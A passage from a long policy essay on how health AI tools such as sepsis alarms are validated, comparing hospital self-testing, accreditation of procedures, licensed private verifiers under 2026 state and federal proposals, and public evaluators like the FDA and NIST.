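Other hospitals, however, have been slow to act on Michigan's findings. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Some of them may have good reason, because the first version performs much better at some sites than at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of that version.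 A hospital can only know whether it performs well there by testing it.

### Which hospitals test their tools

Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI tool in clinical use. Michigan could measure accuracy, though doing so took a study with a dozen authors. Califf's doubt is harder to dismiss if validation means showing that patients do better, because neither the Michigan study nor the one at four health systems measured whether the alerts saved lives.

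Most hospitals that use predictive AI report doing some testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a federally funded survey that about half of US hospitals answered. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 71% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had checked them for bias, up from 44%.

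Hospitals differ widely. The table gives the share of hospitals using AI in 2024 that had done each kind of check on most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
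| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than being in a city. Independent hospitals made no real progress over the year. In 2023, 44% of them had checked their AI tools for accuracy and 30% had checked them for bias.

Even these figures probably overstate how much local validation hospitals do. The survey asked about evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent system had tested the tool at a flagship hospital in the city. For the rural hospital, that is closer to a laboratory test than to local validation. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and 15% didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy.

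Hospitals that can't test AI often don't use it either. Only 37% of independent hospitals had any predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems. Based on these figures, about a fifth of all hospitals in each group were running predictive AI without having checked most of it for accuracy. A rule requiring local validation might therefore push many independent hospitals to give up their good tools along with the bad ones.

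Limited capacity only partly explains why some hospitals don't test their AI tools. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Paige Nong and colleagues studied the 2023 survey and found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers suggested that other hospitals might hold back because of cost or a lack of technical staff, but also because they underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe that nobody requires it. More money would therefore not solve the whole problem, since some hospitals could test but don't because nobody makes them.

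The evidence on cost is mostly anecdotal. One rich hospital reported spending millions of dollars a year to CHAI's Brian Anderson, but that may reflect the hospital's ambitions more than the minimum a hospital would need to spend. But the number of tools keeps growing. By 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) argues for local evaluation of these tools too, because a general-purpose model still has to meet particular clinical needs. Testing them is likely to take more labour than testing tools that raise alarms, because software can compare an alarm with a list of diagnoses, while a clinician has to read an AI-written summary to judge whether it left out something important.

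### What a small hospital can learn from 40 cases

Suppose Lantern's rural buyer is willing to test the tool and has the staff to do it. The hospital admits 2,000 adults a year and 2% of them develop sepsis, so it has 40 cases, as many as the hospital in the earlier example. If the measured sensitivity, the share of cases Lantern catches, is 80%, the margin of error is again 12 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40)).

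Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases. The rural hospital would need two and a half to five years to collect that many, and Epic replaced its first sepsis model after about four years.

Forty sepsis cases are still enough to reveal a very poor tool, though too few to show whether Lantern catches 75% of cases or 85%. A tool as poor as Epic's first model was at Michigan would catch about 13 of the 40, and a tool that truly catches 80% would almost never do so badly by chance. Within a year, a small hospital can also measure false alarms well enough to judge whether they would overwhelm its nurses, because it has 1,960 patients without sepsis. If Lantern wrongly flags 10% of those patients, the margin of error is only about 1.3 points.

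Bias is harder for a small hospital to check. If 8 of the 40 patients with sepsis are Black, the margin of error for them is nearly 30 percentage points. The hospital can truthfully report in a survey that it has checked for bias, even if it learned almost nothing from the check.

Pooling records from 25 such hospitals would narrow these margins, but it can hide differences between sites. Suppose that Lantern catches 85% of cases at 20 of the hospitals and 60% at the other five, where nurses enter vital signs late. The pooled result would be 80% with a narrow margin, which would hide the fact that five hospitals miss two cases in five. Epic's second version does perform differently between sites. With a single threshold of 37, the alarm would catch 60% of cases at Emory and fewer at Michigan.

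The best answer is probably to run the same test at many hospitals and report both individual and combined results. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this at their four health systems without patient data leaving any site. A small hospital's own result would still have a wide margin of error, but the hospital could see whether it looked like the others, and hospitals with similar ways of working could pool their cases. However, somebody would have to write the common method, help the weaker sites run it and pay for the work. CHAI's network failed because it had no customer to pay for much the same thing.

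### Certifying the hospital's procedures

Several accreditors now offer something cheaper. They inspect how an organisation looks after its AI and leave the testing of tools to the organisation.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026, building on the guidance it had written with CHAI. The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Any health care organisation can apply, but the programme does not validate or certify any product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

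Hospitals have a lot of freedom in how they meet the requirements. Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that each organisation decides what its governance looks like and which tools it covers. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, would exclude the AI in the laundry's washing machines and probably include a CT scanner, but said each organisation should decide for itself. The Joint Commission also considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but dropped the idea because staff at small hospitals may hold several roles. The chief operating officer may also fix the boiler, for example.

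That is a sensible concession to small hospitals, but it makes the certificate harder to interpret. Under the programme, hospitals should keep a register of AI products. Two hospitals could both be certified even if one lists its sepsis alarm as clinical AI and the other treats the alarm as an ordinary feature of its record system and never reviews it.

In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that the first certificate went to Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system. The system had been refining its AI governance for years, so it was not among the organisations that most needed a blueprint.

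URAC named the first three holders of its AI accreditation the same month, and none of them is a hospital. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes them as a specialty pharmacy business, a company that runs population-health platforms, and a consulting firm called RediMinds. The review covers risk controls, monitoring and human oversight. It led RediMinds to write rules on employees' use of unapproved AI tools and on the data they may enter into public chatbots. Patients may well be safer as a result, but a buyer can't learn from the accreditation how often RediMinds' software is right.

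The American College of Radiology announced a third scheme, for radiology facilities that use AI, on 1 December 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will examine governance, deployment and monitoring, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026), so it has no results yet. Inspecting procedures makes more sense in radiology than in most of health AI because the FDA oversees software that analyses scans, and the college can concentrate on how facilities use products the agency has already reviewed. For record-based software outside the FDA's remit, a certificate for the hospital's procedures may be the only outside check.

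How much these schemes achieve depends mostly on what monitoring they require. Suppose that in 2019 a hospital had a committee, a register, trained staff and a written plan to monitor Epic's first sepsis model. If the inspector accepted the plan, the hospital would pass and the model would go on missing cases. If the inspector asked for last quarter's count of missed cases and false alarms, the hospital would have to produce one and would probably discover the problem. Whether inspectors will ask for such counts can be judged partly from the Joint Commission's record in inspecting hospitals.

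### Telling other hospitals

When one hospital finds a fault, others benefit only if they hear about it. Michigan published its results, but a busy community hospital is unlikely to write a journal article.

ECRI, a non-profit that investigates safety problems in medicine, has started to collect such findings. In August 2026 ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network to record and investigate errors involving AI, and called for more data on them. By November it was seeking hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Its head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline. On 3 December ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use.

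Error reports work best for mistakes that people can see, such as an invented finding in a patient's notes. If a sepsis alarm fails to go off, staff may put the patient's decline down to the disease and never learn that the software should have flagged it. Finding such misses requires someone to go back through the records, which is local validation. Error reports also don't include how often people used the tool, so ten complaints could mean that it is bad or only that it is widely used. The FDA contract concerns medical devices, so it may not cover the record-based software that Congress removed from that category.

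## The case for licensed private verifiers

CHAI's laboratories had no paying customer, and the accreditors that inspect hospitals leave the testing of tools to the hospitals. A third group of proposals would address both problems by law. Government would license private firms to check AI systems, and would either reward developers for hiring one or require them to. Much of the lawmaking so far concerns frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, and would not cover a product like Lantern. But the theory behind it applies to any industry, and in some ways it suits health care better than it suits frontier AI.

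### Regulatory markets

The theory comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), by a scholar at Johns Hopkins University and an employee of Anthropic, an AI developer that such a scheme would regulate. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, so governments have left the details to industry standards bodies, which end up making choices that belong to voters. The private Franklin Institute could write safety standards for riverboat boilers in 1836 without a vote because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But an ISO/IEC report on bias in AI offers statistical measures of discrimination, even though judges, juries and legislators have argued for decades over what counts as discrimination.

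Their solution divides the work roughly as follows:

1. Government sets the outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or non-profit, that can show their methods would achieve the outcome.
3. Companies have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but they can choose which and can switch.
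4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
5. Government measures the results among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Suppose a state required every sepsis alarm to catch at least 75% of cases and wrongly flag no more than 10% of patients without sepsis. The developer of Lantern, one such alarm, would have to sign up with one of, say, three licensed regulators. One regulator might take a live feed from every hospital that uses Lantern and notice within a week that a rural hospital enters vital signs late. Another might send nurses to read charts twice a year. The state would let the regulators choose their methods and check the results using a random sample of patient records from each regulator's hospitals. If a sample held 1,000 cases of sepsis and the alarm had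 caught only 680, it would have missed the standard by 7 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 3 points, and the regulator could lose its licence.

A private regulator of this kind would write the rules as well as audit compliance with them. Unlike the central laboratory, it could also monitor the tool in each hospital.

Hadfield and Clark expect that private regulators could change their methods without waiting for a new statute and hire people who understand the technology. These regulators would also have a commercial reason to invest in better ways of checking AI, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build. Their precedent is finance, where new reporting rules after the 2008 crisis created a market for software that automates compliance. They acknowledge that the precedent is only partial. Those vendors mostly automated rules that regulators had already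 written, whereas a private regulator of AI would have to work out the rules itself.

A related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), predicts even greater gains from innovation. It forecasts that AI agents will let small teams do far more intellectual work than they can now, which would change how regulation is done. It proposes that competing private bodies experiment because nobody yet knows what the best arrangement would be.

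The claim about speed is less convincing. Hadfield and Clark first published their idea in December 2019, and California's 2026 law on private verifiers gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as one. A private regulator may work quickly once it is licensed, but government must first design the licence. Governments can also write technical tests themselves. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. They note that China produced the standard quickly, though nobody knows how it will affect the quality or cost of the systems.

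### What the market needs in order to work

Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets would work everywhere. Each field needs enough clients to support several regulators, and government may have to cap the share of the market that any one regulator can serve. Clients must be able to switch regulators easily. Government must know enough to judge the results, and regulators must believe that it would take away a licence.

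Measurement matters most, because it is meant to stop private regulators from competing by lowering safety standards. In theory, they compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since all of them have to reach the same outcome to keep their licences. If government can't measure that outcome well, a regulator can also become cheaper by requiring less. The evidence on whether assessors do this in practice comes from older industries.

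Sepsis alarms would be fairly easy to measure because hospitals see many cases and researchers can look back through the records to find out who had sepsis. Results would still differ between hospitals, as they did for Epic's second model, so a private regulator with bad results could reasonably blame its clients' record-keeping or mix of patients. The state would need to adjust for such differences and look at individual hospitals as well as the total.

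Frontier AI is a much harder case. Hadfield and Clark use the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Here, the testers would check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would then judge whether the methods of each firm that applied to be licensed justify "high confidence" that a model could resist the best known attacks. The experts would also define "high confidence" and revise the definition over time.

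This example includes no measure of outcomes. If a firm approves ten models and nobody uses them to make a weapon, government learns very little about whether the firm is any good. Government experts have to judge the firm's methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge that government supposedly lacks. A few experts could perhaps judge five firms when they couldn't test every model, so the scheme might still save work. But it would only reduce government's need for expertise, not remove it.

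Verifiers of frontier AI would also have few clients. Six companies signed the White House's accord on AI safety in September 2026. If three verifiers shared them equally, each would have two clients, and a verifier that lost one would lose half its business. Fathom, the non-profit that has done most to turn the theory into bills, concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification of ordinary products better than mandatory verification of catastrophic risks, and leaves open whether there should be a single verifier. Health care, with hundreds of products and thousands of hospitals, comes closer to the conditions that Hadfield and Clark describe.

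### Why a company would buy verification

In the original theory, companies buy verification because the law requires it. Fathom would keep that requirement only for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. For ordinary injuries and property damage, it prefers a voluntary system that rewards companies with market advantage, access to insurance and "legal clarity".

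Market advantage has been a weak incentive for certification in health care. Developers would get their sepsis alarms certified if enough hospitals refused to buy uncertified ones, but few hospitals demanded certificates from CHAI's laboratories. Government is a larger customer and could do more. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias. A state could also ask those vendors for a licensed verifier's report.

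An insurer could charge a verified developer less, or refuse to cover an unverified one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would select and pay their verifiers under most current proposals. It proposes a system centred instead on liability insurance, which developers would have to carry. An insurer that underestimated a risk would then lose its own money, while a verifier that made the same mistake might lose only some reputation.

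This argument works well where injuries lead to claims, but less well for a tool like Lantern, whose missed cases may go unnoticed and never lead to a lawsuit. The insurer would then pay nothing and have no reason to raise the price.

Protection from lawsuits is the most valuable reward that a state can offer without spending money, and it caused the most trouble in California.

### California's offer of liability protection

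Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. An early version of the bill would have had the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from any that stopped meeting their requirements. The Dispatch described the reward for certification as a shield against all tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage).

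According to a legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the person suing could try to prove otherwise. People who sue for negligence generally have to prove carelessness anyway. Under the presumption, they would also have had to overcome the certificate, probably with expensive expert witnesses.

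Supporters thought that this would raise standards. In *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman presented legal protection as the reward for submitting to private certifiers, and hoped that competition would drive the improvement. Certification would appeal to developers because "reasonable care" in AI is vague, and a certificate would tell them in advance roughly what a court would expect.

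Legal protection for certified developers makes the choice of certifier more important. AI Frontiers argues that verifiers whom developers select and pay have a financial incentive that can conflict with strict standards. If a certificate helps defeat lawsuits, a developer has more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and an injured patient bears some of the loss from the certifier's mistake. Lawsuits are also one way the public learns that a certificate was wrong, so discouraging them would make bad certifiers harder to detect.

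Legislators dropped the presumption when they rewrote the bill to replace the attorney general with a new state commission. By January 2026, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have the commission oversee IVOs. By June, the bill would also have it write two sets of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced one for developers that went well beyond the law. IVOs would judge systems against the advanced standard.

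Business groups still objected, but for different reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting standards in different states and pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. To address this problem, Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators hold licences in many places and that governments recognise each other's approvals, but the bill did not provide for that.

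The Chamber's objection has some force against a commission that writes every standard itself, but less against the original theory, in which the commission would set goals and leave the technical work to others. Even then, someone would have to decide how many missed sepsis cases are acceptable, and seven people with no medical training would find that difficult.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much smaller law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and no advanced standard. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Companies do not have to hire an IVO, and an IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors.

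Only one sentence of the liability offer remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can therefore show the court its audit, and the court can decide how much weight to give it. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit.

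Connecticut kept more of the original bargain. According to AI Frontiers, its pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Because participation is voluntary, the pilot may show whether a modest legal advantage is enough to attract customers.

### The 2026 measures compared

Illinois took the most direct route to creating customers for verifiers. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. A similar bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), is still pending.

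Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. Legislators could consider such a bill in early 2027. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists HB 797 and its companion SB 384 among enacted laws on developers and users of AI, which may suggest that Virginia has gone further than it has.

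In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. They had not introduced it when DLA Piper published *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) the next day. According to AI Frontiers, its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July and kept the requirement that the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

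The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but it is not legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

| Measure | Who selects and pays the assessor | Who licenses the assessor | What the assessor checks | What becomes public | What follows a failure |
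|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Any company that wants an audit | A state agency designates IVOs | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Criteria for IVOs; the law does not require publication of audit results | The agency can suspend an IVO; the law sets no penalty for failing an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The developer | No licensing scheme | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | A high-level summary from the developer | The auditor reports deviations and recommends changes; the attorney general can read the report |
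| Virginia HB 797 (law) | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | The developer, twice a year | A federal centre for AI standards | Compliance, and whether the developer's safety measures are adequate | The centre's summaries of combined findings | Attorneys general can seek court orders or penalties |
| New York S. 10373 (pending) | The developer | The state, from 2029 | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework, and the accuracy of its public statements | A summary from the verifier within 60 days | Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
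| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Nobody | Whether internal safety controls work | No dated commitment to publish audits | A company team responds, and a board committee oversees it |

None of these is a regulatory market in Hadfield and Clark's sense. Illinois creates demand for auditors but does not license them, while California will designate verifiers but does not require anyone to hire them. The federal draft came closest because it included both a duty to hire a verifier and a licence that government could revoke.

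Developers would also choose their own assessor under every measure that specifies who chooses. The New York bill would at least forbid developers and verifiers to hold financial stakes in each other. It would also let the state temporarily bar staff who leave a verifier from taking jobs with frontier developers.

Several of the measures largely let the developer set the standard. Suppose a company's safety framework promises one test a year for dangerous biological knowledge. Under the New York bill, a verifier would confirm that the test took place and could point out where the framework was vague, but the company could comply even if the test was weak. The federal draft would also have had IVOs assess whether the framework was adequate. Fathom considers that assessment essential and compares it to crash-testing a car instead of checking the manufacturer's paperwork.

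Virginia's original bill, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), had a similar problem. Each applicant for a licence would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, and the state would have decided whether the plan was adequate. In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government instead sets the outcome itself, because that choice is political.

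The bill was also unusually strict about revoking licences. The state would have had to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused the kind of serious harm the verifier had undertaken to prevent, unless the state gave it a chance to correct the problem. That would give verifiers a strong incentive to be careful. But even a good sepsis alarm misses some patients, and a verifier might reasonably refuse to approve any alarm if one death could end its business. Sampling results, as in Hadfield and Clark's model, would be fairer because the verifier would be judged on its whole record.

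Supporters of verification also disagree about what should happen when a frontier model fails. According to Fathom, Anthropic would let government block the model's release, the June federal draft would have had attorneys general go to court, and OpenAI would give government only an advisory role. A court order gives the developer more legal protection but could come after the model is already in use.

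Most of this does not affect health care. A company that makes only a sepsis alarm is not a frontier developer, so Illinois' audit rule would not apply to it, though it could volunteer for an audit in California. Another California bill, SB 503, would require developers and health care users to make reasonable efforts to identify AI systems that risk biased effects on health programmes. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version would have required independent audits of such systems, but legislators removed that requirement.

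### Who counts as an auditor

The six companies in the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum internal standards for their safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor that starts work on time may therefore spend its first month without a finished set of controls to check. The companies set no date for completing the audits.

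Audit firms have complained that the accord doesn't say who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't say what qualifications an assessor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with very different audits, and one could announce a favourable report after hiring the firm that designed its safety controls or agreeing on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar complaint and argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

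Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN audits technology companies, so rules that favour accredited firms would bring both of them business and keep some competitors out. But the gap they describe is real. Human Resources Director also reported that the accord names no auditors, and the companies' published deadlines do not fill that gap.

A law doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the profession the statute describes does not exist. Business groups that opposed an earlier version of California's AB 1405 made much the same point in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said they lacked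 standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. That was partly an argument for delay, since auditors are unlikely to train for work that nobody has to buy. Illinois' 2028 start date gives them some time to train.

The qualifications required of auditors will affect what their audits can find. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither group can do the whole job. California's final law defines an AI audit in terms of internal controls, language accountants know well. A team of accountants could establish that Lantern's developer reviews its missed cases every month and keeps proper records. But they would need someone with clinical and statistical training to notice that the developer had counted the cases wrongly.

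## The case against private gatekeepers and for public evaluation

Critics have different reasons for objecting to AI testing by laboratories, hospitals or licensed verifiers rather than by government. Some fear that private assessors will shield established companies from competition, while others think government should judge safety itself. Still others would accept private assessors only if the assessors had a right to see what they needed and did not depend on the company they were judging.

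### Tests run by competitors

CHAI's plan for a network of testing laboratories quickly met opposition. In March 2024, Politico reported that start-ups and their investors, who had no part in the planning, expected the laboratories to favour whoever ran them (Reader, 2024). John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, thought that major universities would probably host them. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied that several of the prospective reviewers ran their own AI incubators, so they could end up judging their competitors' products.

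Suppose a start-up makes Lantern, and the nearest laboratory belongs to a teaching hospital that is developing its own alarm. The hospital could delay Lantern's test, or use the results to learn which patients its own product should handle better. Sealed computing would hide Lantern's code from the hospital, but the hospital would still have an interest in the result. At least one real laboratory has had this overlap. Halamka said in 2024 that the Mayo Clinic's laboratory tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own, according to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

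Republicans in Congress took up the complaint. At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members of CHAI and said the arrangement did "not pass the smell test". Late that year, she and three colleagues sent eleven questions to Micky Tripathi, the health department's acting chief AI officer. The four representatives questioned his office's legal authority over AI and objected to laboratories that would charge fees and consist of "companies that compete".

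Jay Obernolte, who signed that letter, later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which relies on licensed private verifiers. The two positions are compatible if he objected to competitors acting as assessors, or to fees that small companies can't afford, and not to private assessment itself.

In October 2025 the Trump administration went further. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing" to a group that large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded. They wrote that their department would not let CHAI or any other private group act as an unofficial regulator, and would not make taxpayers fund laboratories that it could not hold accountable.

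Their article also wrongly states that Biden's health department gave CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. Becker's Hospital Review reported that O'Neill himself had stressed to Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. But CHAI had been close to government. Tripathi and an FDA official, Troy Tazbaz, sat on its board as non-voting members while in office and later resigned, citing conflicts of interest, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Jeff Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, had told Congress that the agency might consider anything useful CHAI produced, but that neither worked for the other.

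CHAI answered that its work was voluntary. Brian Anderson told Gizmodo that CHAI had nothing to do with regulation and that start-ups joined to get to know their customers. About 700 of its 3,000 members were start-ups, and no company had more than one seat in a working group. But the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors on governance.

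Voluntary schemes can also become hard to refuse. If every large hospital asked for a CHAI certificate, a start-up would need one even if the law did not require it, and O'Neill said he had heard from industry that start-ups felt they had to join. But CHAI had given up its plan for a national network by the time the article appeared. According to Gizmodo, companies that CHAI had certified still offered tests, which hospitals could ask developers to take before a purchase. No law required these tests. O'Neill and Makary were objecting more to the power CHAI might have acquired with official backing than to any power it had.

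The critics had their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which would have had to pay for the tests or explain to customers why they had skipped them. That doesn't make Yoo wrong about incubators, but a much narrower remedy would have dealt with that problem. CHAI could have barred a laboratory from testing any product that competed with one its owner was developing or had invested in, instead of relying mainly on disclosure.

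O'Neill and Makary wanted companies to be able to develop and deploy health AI without the approval of "a narrow, powerful group of insiders". They did not propose a stricter rule or a public laboratory to replace the private ones. At about the same time, the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate the performance of AI. This was a reasonable question, but asking it was not a substitute for testing. Neither action helped a hospital that wanted an outside opinion on Lantern.

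### Judging safety as a public duty

If the objection to CHAI was that a private group would do a regulator's job, the regulator could do it instead. In 2024 Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, told Politico that he would prefer government-regulated clinical trials at many sites, including hospitals outside the big academic centres. This would mean far more oversight than CHAI planned, whereas O'Neill and Makary's objection led to less.

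Anderson replied that laboratories using old records would be cheaper than trials. They would be, but unlike a trial, they can't show whether patients do better when their nurses get the alerts.

The best argument for a public evaluator is that somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A more sensitive sepsis alarm misses fewer patients but sends nurses to more false alarms, so setting the threshold means choosing between patients. Government can fairly safely let a private laboratory count hits and misses. Letting it choose the threshold is riskier, because a public agency answers to a legislature and the courts, while patients who dislike a laboratory's choice cannot vote out its directors.

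Yet the FDA does little testing itself. It decides on AI devices mostly by reviewing evidence that companies have produced. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, criticised the agency for largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks, which often came from limited sets of old data.

The FDA's current plans for generative AI would not obviously change this. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the agency asks how to assess risk, what evidence to require before sale and how to monitor devices afterwards. Under the paper's risk-grading scheme, software that explains a test result to a patient would rank low on independence, while software that orders a drug would rank high on both independence and potential harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in principle but does not want the FDA to apply it to software outside the legal definition of a device.

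The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, health care providers and device companies sent comments (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, called for oversight in proportion to risk. The American Hospital Association sent recommendations on 19 October (AHA 2026).

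Vaidya reported that provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for these devices. That change would relieve hospitals of work many of them can't do and give the FDA more to enforce. But the groups wanted public accountability and didn't ask for public testing, so the company that profits from a good result would still do the evaluation.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, works more closely with developers. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a supervised programme in which companies try out AI medical devices while the regulator, the health service and other experts work out what evidence each product needs. For Lantern, they might find that the maker needs to show how the alarm behaves when vital signs arrive late. Taking part does not count as approval, and private bodies still certify higher-risk devices in Britain.

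Governments test frontier models directly. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. Both began with no power to stop a release and relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. Neither government designed its institute to test hospital software, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans to support a private market in assurance as well.

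NIST's long-running test of face recognition software is probably the best model for a public laboratory. According to Raji and colleagues, companies let NIST run their software through a special interface, so the agency can measure how well the software performs without seeing how it works. A public body could test sepsis alarms in much the same way if it had the patient records.

The face recognition test also shows that a public evaluator can miss something important even when it is independent of the companies and technically capable. For years NIST did not compare error rates between demographic groups. It began only after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by outside researchers, found that commercial software classified some groups' faces much less accurately than others. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white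 men.

### Staff and politics

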